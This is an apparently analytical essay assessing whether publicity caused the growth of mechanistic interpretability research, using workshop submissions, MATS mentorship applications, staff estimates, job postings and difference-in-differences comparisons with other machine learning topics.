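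There is no obviously correct threshold, because AI-written papers can report real research. Arditi and colleagues think AI assistance will persist and can make researchers more productive, and they don't estimate how much of the growth it caused. Sound AI-assisted papers belong in a count of how much research took place, but they inflate a measure of how many people the field attracted, since the same person can now produce more papers. Publicity is supposed to have worked by attracting people, so the 3.6-fold yearly rate is poor evidence of its effect. The rise from 143 to 320 is more useful, as much less of it can be due to AI writing.

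### What the meeting itself can show

A workshop depends first on somebody proposing it, so its existence is limited evidence that a topic has become established, though it is sometimes cited as a sign of this. The organizers of the 2024 workshop wanted to build up the field as well as share results. They offered $1,750 in prizes for the best papers and welcomed software, datasets, negative results and opinion pieces, including work outside what people usually call mechanistic interpretability. Some of the 143 submissions may therefore not be research papers of the kind included in a main-track count.

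The conference then has to choose the proposal. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) describe picking 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before. They read all the proposals themselves and first dropped any with a visible weakness, such as unconfirmed speakers or an unworkable schedule, which left about 70. They expected all of these to make good workshops, but the venue didn't have room for them, so they grouped the proposals by topic and made the final cuts partly on personal taste. When a group wanted to repeat an earlier workshop, they decided case by case whether to allow it or give newcomers a turn.

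Mechanistic interpretability got a workshop in a year when fewer than one in five proposals were accepted. That is some evidence of the field's standing and the organizers' skill, but little evidence of its size. At least 60 proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, and Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful of them. A topic can grow a great deal without gaining many workshops, and a year without a workshop need not mean that interest fell.

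Acceptance rates have a similar problem, since they depend on how much space the venue has. The 2026 workshop had room for about 200 posters, enough for every submission in 2024 but only a quarter of those in 2026. The chairs did not want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they created a category of virtual posters. Differences in acceptance rates between editions therefore reflect venue size and this change of policy as well as the quality of the papers.

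The only attendance figure is over 600, for the NeurIPS 2025 workshop. It comes from *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal for a third workshop by two of the same program chairs, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, who had reason to present the second as a success. Even so, 600 people is a lot for a meeting that received 320 submissions, and it suggests an audience well beyond the authors. But people at a workshop are mostly at the conference already and can walk in out of curiosity, so attendance measures interest more than research, and a single figure can't show growth.

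Some of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's 801 submissions may also be in the counts of main-track papers and preprints. The workshop is non-archival, which means it doesn't formally publish papers, so authors can publish their submissions elsewhere. It invited papers already accepted to ICML's main track and papers under review at NeurIPS, as well as unpublished work.

The same paper can also appear at more than one workshop. "Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains" was among the posters that ICML listed for one of its 2025 workshops, and it was on the program of another interpretability workshop that November.

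### An older workshop as a check

That November meeting was BlackboxNLP, the workshop that language-processing researchers have run since 2018. Unlike the newer workshop, it has a count from before the publicity. Its figures also provide a test of whether the newer workshop grew because established interpretability researchers moved to it from an older one and adopted its label. If many had moved, submissions to BlackboxNLP should have fallen.

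Submissions to the BlackboxNLP workshop rose a little. BlackboxNLP (2022) received 76, counting both full papers and short abstracts, a number its organizers called impressive. BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99. That is a rise of 30% in three years, or about 9% a year, but the 95% range for the growth ratio runs from 0.97 to 1.76, so there may have been no underlying growth.

The number of published papers hasn't grown either. The *BlackboxNLP* page of the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing research, lists 29, 33, 44, 38, 30, 36 and 33 items for the years from 2019 to 2025, including the preface in at least 2022 and 2025. The average was 36 for the first four years and 33 for the last three. These numbers are less informative than submissions, because the organizers accepted about as many papers and abstracts in 2025 (54) as in 2022 (50). Submissions rose over the same period,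 so the acceptance rate fell from about 66% to 55%.

Even if all 76 of BlackboxNLP's 2022 submissions had gone to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop instead, they would make up less than a quarter of its 320 submissions in 2025 and less than a tenth of its 801 in 2026, too few to explain its growth. Researchers may also have come from other venues, such as the interpretability tracks of the main language conferences. Since the newer workshop accepts work that appears elsewhere, authors could submit papers there without giving up their old venue. BlackboxNLP's figures rule out only a large net loss from the older workshop to the newer one.

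BlackboxNLP adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 the organizers' list of topics included probing and several kinds of explanation method but not mechanistic interpretability. In 2025 mechanistic interpretability came first on the list, and the workshop held a competition in locating circuits. Paper titles changed too. In 2022, 8 of the 37 papers in the proceedings had "probe", "probes" or "probing" in the title, and none mentioned circuits, sparse autoencoders, steering or the word "mechanistic". In 2025, none of the 28 full papers had any form of "probe" in the title, and six had one of the newer terms.

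Titles can't show how much of this was a change in vocabulary and how much was a change in method. Sparse autoencoders and probing classifiers are different tools, so a researcher who switched from one to the other changed methods as well as terms. The two communities had also been in contact before the publicity began. Catherine Olsson of Anthropic presented the research on induction heads as an invited speaker in 2022. The older community could have learned of the newer methods from that talk and from the papers, without any press coverage.

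BlackboxNLP therefore took up the field's language and methods while growing slowly, and the newer Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew fast without shrinking it. This test would not detect new researchers who chose the newer workshop for a first paper they would once have sent to BlackboxNLP. Some may have done so, in which case BlackboxNLP would have grown faster without the newer workshop. Their papers would still be new research rather than relabeled old work.

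The two workshops also have different submission rules, which makes the gap in their growth harder to interpret. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* requires full papers to report completed, unpublished work and bars authors from publishing them elsewhere afterward. The alternative is a two-page abstract. A non-archival workshop that takes papers of four to nine pages lets authors publish the same work elsewhere later, so it would attract more submissions, including more hasty ones, even if the two topics were equally popular.

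### Other meetings

Researchers have also started their own meetings on the subject. The first workshop in a New England series, NEMI (2024), had 21 posters, mostly from universities around Boston. The second, NEMI (2025), took place at Northeastern University in August 2025. At least two people, Arnab Sen Sharma and Binxu Wang, presented work at both, so adding the two programs together would overstate the number of researchers.

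A group led by Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT sought donations on the funding site Manifund to hold a mechanistic interpretability workshop at a computer vision conference. The group knew of no earlier workshop on the subject in that field, and said the community interpreting vision models was still smaller than the one interpreting language models.

New meetings like these are weak evidence of growth because the same few people can start or support several of them. David Bau of Northeastern University gave an invited talk at BlackboxNLP in 2022 and was on the speaker list for the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. He also gave the summing-up talk at the first New England meeting and had agreed to speak at the proposed vision workshop.

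## Reading mentorship applications, job postings and staff numbers

Program applications and staff lists are a better guide than paper counts to how many people joined the field. But most of them cover all of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent harm from advanced AI, and only some of the applicants and staff want to do interpretability.

### Applications to MATS

MATS is a mentorship program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025) that applications were growing by 70% a year, and asked whether AI safety was growing at the same rate. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd put the growth at 1.4 to 1.7 times a year, depending on how one analyzes the numbers.

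The totals for individual cohorts show how both figures can be right. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports 461 applicants, and Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues counted 429 for the following winter. The later totals come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned May 2026 analysis of the program's records.

| Cohort | Applications | Ratio to the same season a year earlier | Scholars | Mentors |
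|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | – | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | – | 63 | 23 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 2.6 | about 90 | 40 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 1.5 | about 120 | about 100 |

Applications grew 4.8-fold from summer 2023 to summer 2026, an average of 1.7-fold a year. From summer 2024 to summer 2026, the average was 1.4-fold a year. The first rate is higher because it includes the jump from 461 applications in summer 2023 to 1,184 in summer 2024.

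That jump came within a year of October 2023, but it may reflect the program's growth as well as publicity. MATS had gone from 15 mentors to 40, and it says the summer 2024 cohort included at least four mentors in AI governance, a subject the program had barely covered before. Applicants choose among mentors, so a longer and more varied list should attract people who would have found nothing suitable the year before. There were about 31 applications per mentor in summer 2023, 30 in summer 2024 and 22 in summer 2026, so the number of mentors grew faster than the number of applications.

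The early and late totals may also count different things. Kidd said in the interview that the latest program had accepted 4% or 5% of the people who filled in the first form, but 6.5% to 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors, which implies that 57% to 77% reached the second step. If the 461 were people who had answered mentors' questions and the 1,184 included everyone who had filled in the first form, the comparable figure for 2024 would be roughly 680 to 910, and the ratio would fall from 2.6 to between 1.5 and 2.0.

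The winter 2023–24 cohort provides little evidence on whether publicity had an effect. Part of its program began on November 20, 2023, so some applicants had only a few weeks to react to anything published in October. MATS and its partner had also cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, and Rocket and colleagues had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the cut.

Nearly all the growth in MATS applicants between summer 2024 and summer 2025 came from people with advanced training, who could plausibly publish sooner than beginners. Multiplying the applicant totals by the education percentages in the MATS analysis gives about 520 people at bachelor's level in both summers, while the number at master's level rose from about 380 to 480 and the number at doctoral level from about 240 to 390. The pattern can't be followed into summer 2026 because that cohort's education categories add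 up to only 75%. The commentary beside the table is also unreliable, because it describes the bachelor's share as growing when the table shows it falling from 44% to 35%.

The totals overstate the number of people for two other reasons. Some applicants reapply to later cohorts, so adding cohorts together counts them more than once. AI tools have also made applications, like workshop papers, easier to write. MATS (2026) scored applications with Pangram, the detector the workshop chairs used, and found that the selection process was already penalizing AI-written text without any explicit policy.

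### How many applicants want to do interpretability

The first form in summer 2026 offered five tracks, none devoted to interpretability. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants, counted after merging duplicates, chose the "empirical" track. That track covers interpretability and several other subjects, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Policy and strategy drew 445 applicants and technical governance drew 373, with some people choosing several tracks.

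Interpretability becomes visible only at the third stage, when the remaining applicants pick particular mentors' groups, which MATS calls streams. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports how many people applied to at least one stream of each kind:

| Kind of stream | Streams | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 |
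| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 |

The 604 people who applied to an interpretability stream were 75% of those who reached the third stage if the stage-by-stage count of 804 is right, or 57% if the 1,059 in MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* is right. Both shares overstate the field's appeal, because people could apply to several kinds of stream with little extra effort. The totals for all kinds of stream, including two small groups, add up to 2,250, or at least two kinds per applicant on average. An applicant who preferred control but added an interpretability stream as a backup counts fully in both totals.

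No earlier figure was counted the same way. In the discussion under the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Kidd wrote that interpretability attracted the most interest of any subject among 1,331 applicants for the next two programs. By summer 2026, more people applied to the capability evaluation streams than to interpretability. That may mean interpretability had lost its lead while publicity continued, which would count against the claim. The change may also come from how MATS grouped the streams, since applicants had more evaluation streams to choose from and the interpretability row leaves out Neel Nanda, the field's best-known mentor.

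Nanda selects scholars separately. For winter 2023–24, applicants had to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Rocket and colleagues report that Nanda admitted 30 people to a month of remote training, which ended in a research sprint in pairs, and took 10 of them into the main program. A yearly count of the people who attempt the application task would be the best measure of serious demand for the field, because few people spend ten hours on a subject they picked as a backup. The number Nanda admits doesn't measure this demand well, because it depends on how many people one mentor can supervise.

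Nanda's stream also has its own application dates. General applications for winter 2024–25 were open from September 11 to October 6, and MATS said that Nanda's had already closed. The same magazine article could therefore appear in time for one group of applicants and too late for the other, so comparing applications with publicity requires both sets of dates.

### Why the share of projects doesn't measure demand

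The mix of finished projects is better documented than the mix of applicants. In summer 2023, about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. In winter 2023–24, 37% of scholars' talks involved mechanistic interpretability, and 52% involved interpretability of any kind. Kidd counted scholars' research instead of their talks and put the share for all interpretability at 44% for the same cohort.

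Mechanistic interpretability's share thus nearly doubled between two cohorts while applications fell slightly, so a rush of applicants can't explain the increase. The choice of mentors could, since the process Rocket and colleagues describe starts with the mentors, who then choose scholars to suit their projects. The winter program brought in 16 new mentors, and Nanda's ten scholars alone made up about a sixth of the cohort.

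MATS then decided that it had too much mechanistic interpretability. For summer 2024, it planned to reduce the share of scholar research on interpretability of all kinds from 44% to 35%, with more work on oversight and control. One mentor counted about 8 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 23 in the winter and 11 out of 39 in the summer, a fall from 35% to 28%. Because the program was growing, the number of interpretability scholars probably still rose a little, from about 28 to about 32 if the plan held.

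The next winter, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to take only 80. Twelve outside advisors rated the applicants. MATS found that a smaller share of accepted mentors than of applicants worked on interpretability. The share of interpretability projects at MATS since 2023 therefore mostly reflects how MATS wanted to divide its places among research areas. It would have fallen even if twice as many people had wanted to study interpretability, and a rise would have been equally poor evidence that publicity had an effect.

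### Whether advertising brings applicants

In 2023, MATS unintentionally ran a small test of whether publicity increases applications. Until then it had recruited mainly by word of mouth, on AI safety job boards and forums, and in group chats. For the summer 2023 cohort it added a post on Twitter and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. MATS expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result. Before applications closed, it reported that it had not yet seen a massive influx of applicants from these sources.

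MATS also asked people who filled in its interest form how they had heard of the program. It received 381 responses and concluded that its scholars generally came from AI safety and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

This is evidence against a large effect, but the test was weak. The advertising was for a program and covered all of AI safety, whereas the later publicity was about mechanistic interpretability and reached a different audience. The question was also wrong for this purpose, because someone might read about the field in a magazine, spend six months learning to code experiments, then find MATS on a job board and answer "job board". To learn whether publicity mattered, a program would have to ask applicants what first interested them in interpretability, and when.

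Applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, are evidence for the opposite conclusion. Two days after the post about MATS's growth, Kidd added that BlueDot's applications were growing by a factor of 4.7 a year. In the January interview, Kidd gave the same rate as 370% growth and said it could not continue. Three years at that pace would multiply applications by about 100. Kidd explained the growth by saying that BlueDot had probably done very good marketing.

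If so, promotion can fill an introductory course, but that doesn't show that a press feature can draw people into a research field. Marketing links to an application form, and BlueDot's courses demand much less than MATS does. In 2023 MATS already expected applicants to know about as much as a graduate of such a course. A reader with no background would therefore have appeared in BlueDot's numbers first and in MATS's a cohort or more later, if at all.

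By January 2026 MATS had also begun to advertise, sponsoring the NeurIPS conference and the podcast on which Kidd appeared. Kidd guessed that applications would keep growing by about 1.5 times a year. The summer 2026 total was 1.5 times the previous summer's, the same ratio as for the preceding winter cohort. So the first paid campaign did not visibly speed up growth, although summer 2026 was also the first cohort with a centralized review of applications, which may also have affected the total.

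### From applicants to researchers

Applications to MATS grew 4.8-fold in three years, but places only doubled, from 60 to about 120. The program accepted about 15% of applicants in 2023 and made offers to 5.7% (126 people) in summer 2026. In 2023 it said it was short of money and mentors' time, and more applications don't increase either.

Most of the applicants publicity might have brought to MATS therefore never got in. They could still have affected the field by raising the standard of those who did, or by doing research elsewhere. But the increase in research would be far smaller than the increase in applications, so the 70% figure, which measures applications, would overstate the field's growth.

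Some MATS scholars would have done similar work anyway. When asked what they would most likely have done that winter without MATS, 24% of the winter 2023–24 scholars chose independent alignment research (which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) without a mentor, and 13% chose it with one. Another 21% chose working at a technology company outside the field. Papers by scholars who would have done similar work anyway count toward the field's growth, but only part of the credit for them belongs to MATS, and no more than that part belongs to whatever brought those scholars to the program.

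The program may also have raised the number of papers per person. At the end of the summer 2023 program, 75% of scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Fewer named it during the following program, and Rocket and colleagues suggest that scholars had chosen publishable projects more deliberately. If so, some of the rise in papers in 2024 and 2025 came from people who would previously have written a forum post or nothing at all.

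Kidd said that 80% of the program's 446 alumni had found permanent work in AI safety, including some who live on research grants. That figure is probably too high if it comes from the program's alumni survey, which MATS says is voluntary and attracts the more successful alumni.

### Counting staff

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most complete list of jobs in the field. It covers about 70 organizations in technical AI safety and gives each one's founding year, category and estimated staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The organizations still active in 2025 had 604 FTEs in total. An exponential curve fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025 gave annual growth of 21% in FTEs and 24% in organizations.

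Ten organizations are labeled "interpretability", and they have 122 FTEs in total. Seven of them were founded in 2023 or later, and these have 65 of the FTEs. The largest of the seven are Goodfire, with 29, and Transluce, with 15. More than half of the field's jobs therefore seem to have appeared at about the time of the publicity.

However, McAleese labels whole organizations, and the labels fit some of them badly. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are listed under interpretability, although the company also has an alignment science team that does other work. All 30 of Google DeepMind's are listed under miscellaneous research, although McAleese says the estimate includes its mechanistic interpretability team. Leaving Anthropic out lowers the interpretability total to 82, and adding all of DeepMind raises it to 152. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then guessed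 the numbers intuitively. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

A more serious problem is that the list has only one staff number for each organization. To draw a curve, McAleese assumed that every organization had always been the size it was in 2025. The curve therefore shows DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who had been around in 2015 objected that the field had at most 30 people then, not the estimated 50 or so. McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high and gave the assumption of constant size as the reason.

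Under that assumption, the total changes only when an organization starts or closes. An organization that grows from one person to 40 adds nothing to the curve after its first year. If most organizations grew after they started, the early totals are too high and the estimated growth rate is too low.

McAleese's 2022 estimate used a different rule, in which an organization starts with one person and grows in a straight line. For an organization founded in year *f* that has *N* staff in 2025, the number in year *t* is

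1 + (*N* − 1) × (*t* − *f*) / (2025 − *f*).

Goodfire, founded in 2024, would have had one person that year and 29 the next. The two rules give quite different staffing histories for the ten interpretability organizations.

| Year | FTEs if size never changed | FTEs if growth was linear from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

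From 2023 to 2025 the yearly growth factor is 1.4 under the first rule and 2.1 under the second. The first rule also produces the break we would expect if publicity had increased growth. Its factor rises from 1.1 in 2023 to 1.9 in 2024, but there is no growth in 2025 because no organization on the list was founded that year. The second rule gives factors of 2.2, 1.9 and 2.3, with no break after 2023. Both rules use the same ten organizations and 122 jobs, so the apparent jump in 2024 depends on the first rule's assumption about the past, which McAleese has already conceded is unrealistic. The second rule, which is linear, is not much more trustworthy, since few companies start with a single employee and then hire at a constant rate.

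Comparing two estimates made at different times avoids this problem. McAleese counted about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 604 in 2025, which is growth of 26% a year. But the later list is also more thorough, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and calculated that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low if the pattern continued. The field lacks staff counts for the same teams at several dates, which someone could compile from archived copies of the teams' websites.

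Founding dates are also weak evidence of publicity's effect, because the founders had often been in the field for some time. Kidd named the founders of Timaeus and Simplex among MATS alumni. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus was already a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24, so attention that began in October 2023 can't have drawn Hoogland into the field. Publicity may still have helped such founders raise money or recruit.

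As a rough comparison, applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, and the technical safety workforce by about 1.2 to 1.3. Kidd thought the most likely reason for the gap was that employers set a very high bar, though a shortage of founders was another possibility. If that is right, a lack of interested people was not limiting the number of jobs, and attracting more people would have done little to increase it.

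### Why job postings are the weakest series

A job posting shows that an employer has money and a plan to hire, which doesn't require any new interest among researchers. There are also few employers. In the 2024 discussion, Nanda listed Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as good places for an interpretability researcher, and Apollo Research and various academic labs as the main others. A count of job postings would therefore follow the hiring plans of three companies, and one company's budget can change the whole count.

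The number of open postings also rises when hiring gets harder. If employers post *λ* new jobs a month and each stays open for *W* months, the number open at any time averages

*L* = *λ* × *W*.

An employer that posts two jobs a month and fills each in three months has six open on average. If it starts taking six months to fill each one, it has twelve open, although it is creating jobs no faster than before. This could easily happen in the market Kidd described. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and a clear need, but that people who met their standard were extremely hard to find. On fast-growing teams, a new person had to be worth the extra management, and one manager in Anthropic's alignment science group was already supervising 18 people.

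Many hires never appear as postings. Rocket and colleagues mention mentors who hired their own scholars straight after the program, and Kidd advised job seekers to write to companies directly instead of relying on job boards. As a field grows and its employers become more formal, they are likely to advertise more of the jobs they once filled through acquaintances. Postings would then rise faster than employment. Counting each job once, by the date it first appeared, would correct for slow hiring but not for this increase in advertising.

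## Comparing the growth with the rest of machine learning

Machine learning conferences were expanding quickly too. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 14,399 main-track papers at their five conferences in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025, a rise of 37.5%. At that rate, the 27 mechanistic interpretability papers of 2024 would have become about 37 in 2025. The actual number was 100, so general growth accounts for only about 10 of the 73 added papers.

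The choice of conferences makes little difference to this baseline. From 2024 to 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR grew by 6%, while ICLR and ACL each grew by about 65%. Three of the five conferences had papers with the field's label. Whichever three they were, growth at their combined rate would have turned 27 papers into at most 41.

Mechanistic interpretability's share of all papers rose from 11 per 10,000 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. Using shares removes the effect of anything that applies equally to every topic, such as more lenient reviewing or easier drafting with AI tools. Leniency doesn't seem to explain much of the growth at NeurIPS anyway. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and that the acceptance rate of 24.5% was in line with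 earlier years.

The baseline is still rising. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 5,357 accepted papers, up from 3,704 the year before, so a topic needed 45% more papers there to keep its share. Any comparison that includes 2026 should show ACL separately, because its *Main Conference* call for that year had a special theme on the internal workings of models, and some of any increase there would come from that theme.

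### Language-model papers as the baseline

Many of those 19,800 papers are on subjects that language models barely affected. Papers with a keyword containing "language model" are a closer comparison, and Khanbayov and Kurban found 944 of them in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. For every hundred such papers, there were about 1.4 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023 and 2.7 in 2025. If mechanistic interpretability had grown only as fast as language-model research, it would have gone from 13 papers in 2023 to about 51 in 2025.

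Mechanistic interpretability research grew about twice as fast as language-model research over two years, but the 95% range for that factor is wide, from 1.1 to 3.5, because the starting count is only 13.

A second count suggests that nearly all of this extra growth came in 2025. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify papers from 77 computer science conferences by their titles and abstracts. The model classed 3,854 papers from 2023 and 7,109 from 2024 as related to language models, a growth ratio of 1.84. At that rate, mechanistic interpretability would have had 24 main-track papers in 2024, compared with the actual 27.

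The two counts differ for earlier years. The keyword count grew by a factor of at least 2.8 between 2022 and 2023, while the count by Xia and colleagues grew by a factor of 1.9. The counts cover different conferences, but some of the gap probably arose because authors began using the phrase "language model" for work they would once have described differently. If that continued after 2023, the keyword baseline is too high and the field's relative growth was larger than it appears.

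### Difference-in-differences with other fast-growing topics

Economists call this kind of calculation difference-in-differences. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, define it as the change in a group that received some treatment minus the change in a group that did not. For growth ratios it takes the form

*D* = log(*M*₂ / *M*₁) − log(*C*₂ / *C*₁)

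where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the field's earlier and later counts and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are those of the comparison. Raising e to the power *D* turns the result back into a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means that both grew equally. With all accepted papers as the comparison, *D* for 2024 to 2025 is 1.31 − 0.32 = 0.99, and e^0.99 is about 2.7. That is the same as the rise in the field's share from 19 to 51 per 10,000.

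Khanbayov and Kurban also list ten fast-growing topics, including mechanistic interpretability and these five:

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth ratio, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | – | 47 | 216 | 4.6 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (a model looks up documents before answering) | 1 | 22 | 97 | 4.4 |
| Flow matching (a way to train image generators and similar models) | 1 | 30 | 118 | 3.9 |
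| State space models (an alternative to the transformer) | 3 | 11 | 42 | 3.8 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Scaling laws (formulas for how models improve with size and data) | 10 | 19 | 63 | 3.3 |

The five other topics have an average log growth of 1.38, so *D* is 1.31 − 1.38 = −0.07. By this comparison, mechanistic interpretability had 7% fewer papers in 2025 than expected, 100 instead of about 108. The field grew either 2.7 times as much as the comparison group or slightly less than it, depending on which group is used.

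*D* measures the effect of publicity only if the comparison topics grew as mechanistic interpretability would have without the publicity. Roth and colleagues call this assumption parallel trends. The publicity must also have had no effect before it began, and no effect on the comparison topics.

The five topics fail the parallel trends assumption because Khanbayov and Kurban listed them for having grown fast. Their stated minimum was 3.5-fold growth from 2024 to 2025, although scaling laws fell short of it. If every comparison topic has grown at least 3.5-fold, a topic that grew 3.7-fold can be at most 6% ahead, so the calculation would have found almost no effect even if publicity had produced most of that topic's papers.

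The comparison also starts too late. Most of the 2024 papers were submitted to conferences after October 2023, so the starting count includes any effect publicity had already had by then. Some of the comparison topics, especially reasoning models, also had publicity of their own.

The table does show that growth like this is not unusual. Eight of the other nine topics grew faster than mechanistic interpretability, and 126 topics met a looser set of criteria for rapid recent growth. Khanbayov and Kurban also followed all 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022, whether or not they later grew. Thirty of them, or 13.5%, had at least tripled by their best year between 2023 and 2025. Tripling was a fairly low threshold, since the conferences as a whole grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025.

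Topics with early momentum were much more likely to take off. By 2022, 71 of the 223 topics were new, growing fast and present at three or more conferences. Of these, 19 later tripled (27%), compared with 11 of the other 152 (7%). Mechanistic interpretability was also new and growing before the publicity, so it had a better chance of taking off than a typical topic. But early momentum often didn't last. Federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data, was among the 71 and peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, hardly more than the general growth. Mechanistic interpretability also grew far more than the threefold increase used in this comparison, rising 7.7-fold between 2023 and 2025.

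The result can also depend on whether the analyst compares ratios or numbers of papers. *D* uses ratios, and by that measure mechanistic interpretability grew 3% less than state space models from 2024 to 2025. But it gained 73 papers, while state space models gained 31. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) notes that trends can be parallel in logarithms but not in the original numbers, or the reverse. Ratios suit research topics better because a topic with more researchers normally adds more papers, but that is a judgment about how fields grow, which the data here can't confirm.

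### Choosing fair comparison topics

A fair comparison chooses topics using only what was known before October 2023. An analyst would first settle the topic labels, then keep topics that had about as many papers in 2023 as mechanistic interpretability, which had 13, and that had grown at a similar rate over the preceding years. The publicity can't have affected the 2023 counts, because the submission deadlines for all five conferences fell before it. Matching topics by how many of their papers concern language models would also help, as would dropping any that later had a burst of press coverage.

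The data for this are public. Khanbayov and Kurban have released their topic labels for every paper. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) compiles the abstracts of all 24,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, including rejected ones, with labels based on keywords. All of these submissions, even those for ICLR 2024, predate the publicity, so they are well suited to choosing the topics. An analyst could then follow those topics in later submissions, which ICLR also publishes.

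Of the nine other topics in the fast-growth table, only scaling laws started at a similar size. It grew from 10 papers in 2023 to 63 in 2025, a factor of 6.3, while mechanistic interpretability grew from 13 to 100. At the growth rate of scaling laws, mechanistic interpretability would have had 82 papers in 2025, so its actual count was 22% higher. But the 95% range for that comparison runs from half as much growth as scaling laws to three times as much, and scaling laws was itself chosen from a table of fast-growing topics.

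Matching topics on earlier growth is a loose test when the counts are this small. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that the field rose from 3 Web of Science records in 2022 to 9 in 2023. The 95% range for that ratio runs from 0.8 to 11, so a topic that shrank slightly and one that grew tenfold would both count as matches. Roth and colleagues warn that tests of earlier trends often lack the power to detect a difference. One remedy they describe is to allow the trends to diverge after the treatment by as much as they did before it, then check whether any effect remains.

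The comparison also has only one treated topic, while standard methods for calculating uncertainty assume many. An analyst can instead repeat the calculation for each comparison topic, as if that topic had received the publicity. If mechanistic interpretability had the largest *D* among, say, 40 topics, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but if it ranked tenth, there would be little evidence that publicity had an effect.

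### Explainable AI

The nearest comparison is the rest of explainable AI, the wider effort to explain what AI models do. It shares many of mechanistic interpretability's conferences and reviewers, but the publicity was not about its older methods. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model then picked out the papers that were mainly about explaining models and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the paper claimed to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability.

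The survey covers two editions of each conference, one with a submission deadline before October 2023 and one with a deadline after it, which allows a proper before-and-after comparison. Moshkovitz and colleagues give percentages, and the counts below are the whole numbers that fit them. These counts add up to 611 papers, close to the 617 in the survey.

| Editions compared | Mechanistic interpretability papers | Other explainability papers | Relative growth |
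|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 and 2024 | 20 to 29 | 93 to 95 | 1.4 |
| ICML 2023 and 2024 | 3 to 14 | 35 to 67 | 2.4 |
| ICLR 2024 and 2025 | 18 to 49 | 74 to 114 | 1.8 |
| All three | 41 to 92 | 202 to 276 | 1.6 |

The last column shows the growth ratio of the mechanistic papers divided by that of the other explainability papers. For the three conferences together it is 1.6, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 2.5. The other explainability papers grew by 37%, about as much as the conferences themselves (41%), so their share of conference papers stayed about the same. If mechanistic interpretability had grown at the same rate as these other papers, the later editions would have had about 56 mechanistic papers instead of 92.

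This is better evidence of unusual growth than the table of fast-growing topics, but relabeling affects it twice, because a relabeled paper leaves the comparison group and joins the treated one. If 30 of the 92 later papers were relabeled in this way, there would be no relative growth. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that researchers present many papers on sparse autoencoders as mechanistic interpretability. Such papers also fit under the older heading of concept-based explanation. The classification is also imperfect. The team agreed with 88% of the 25 model answers they checked by hand.

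Researchers who really switched topics would have the same double effect. Publicity might have drawn people away from feature attribution, an older approach that scores how much each part of the input mattered to the output. Feature attribution's share of explainability papers fell from 18% to 11% at NeurIPS but rose by a percentage point or less at ICML and ICLR, so there was no general move away from it.

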